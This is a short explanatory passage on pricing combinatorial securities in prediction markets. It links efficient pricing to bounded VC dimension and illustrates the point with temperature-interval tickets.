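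*Designing Automated Market Makers for Combinatorial Securities* (2024) shows that a collection of tickets can be priced efficiently under that rule if and only if it has a bounded VC dimension, which is the size of the largest group of outcomes from which the tickets can pick out every subset. Tickets on whether a temperature will fall between two limits have a VC dimension of 2. They can pick out every subset of any two temperatures, but no such ticket can include 10 and 30 degrees without including 20. A market that sells only these tickets can keep its prices coherent efficiently, but its customers can't bet on "below 15 degrees or above 25" with a single ticket.
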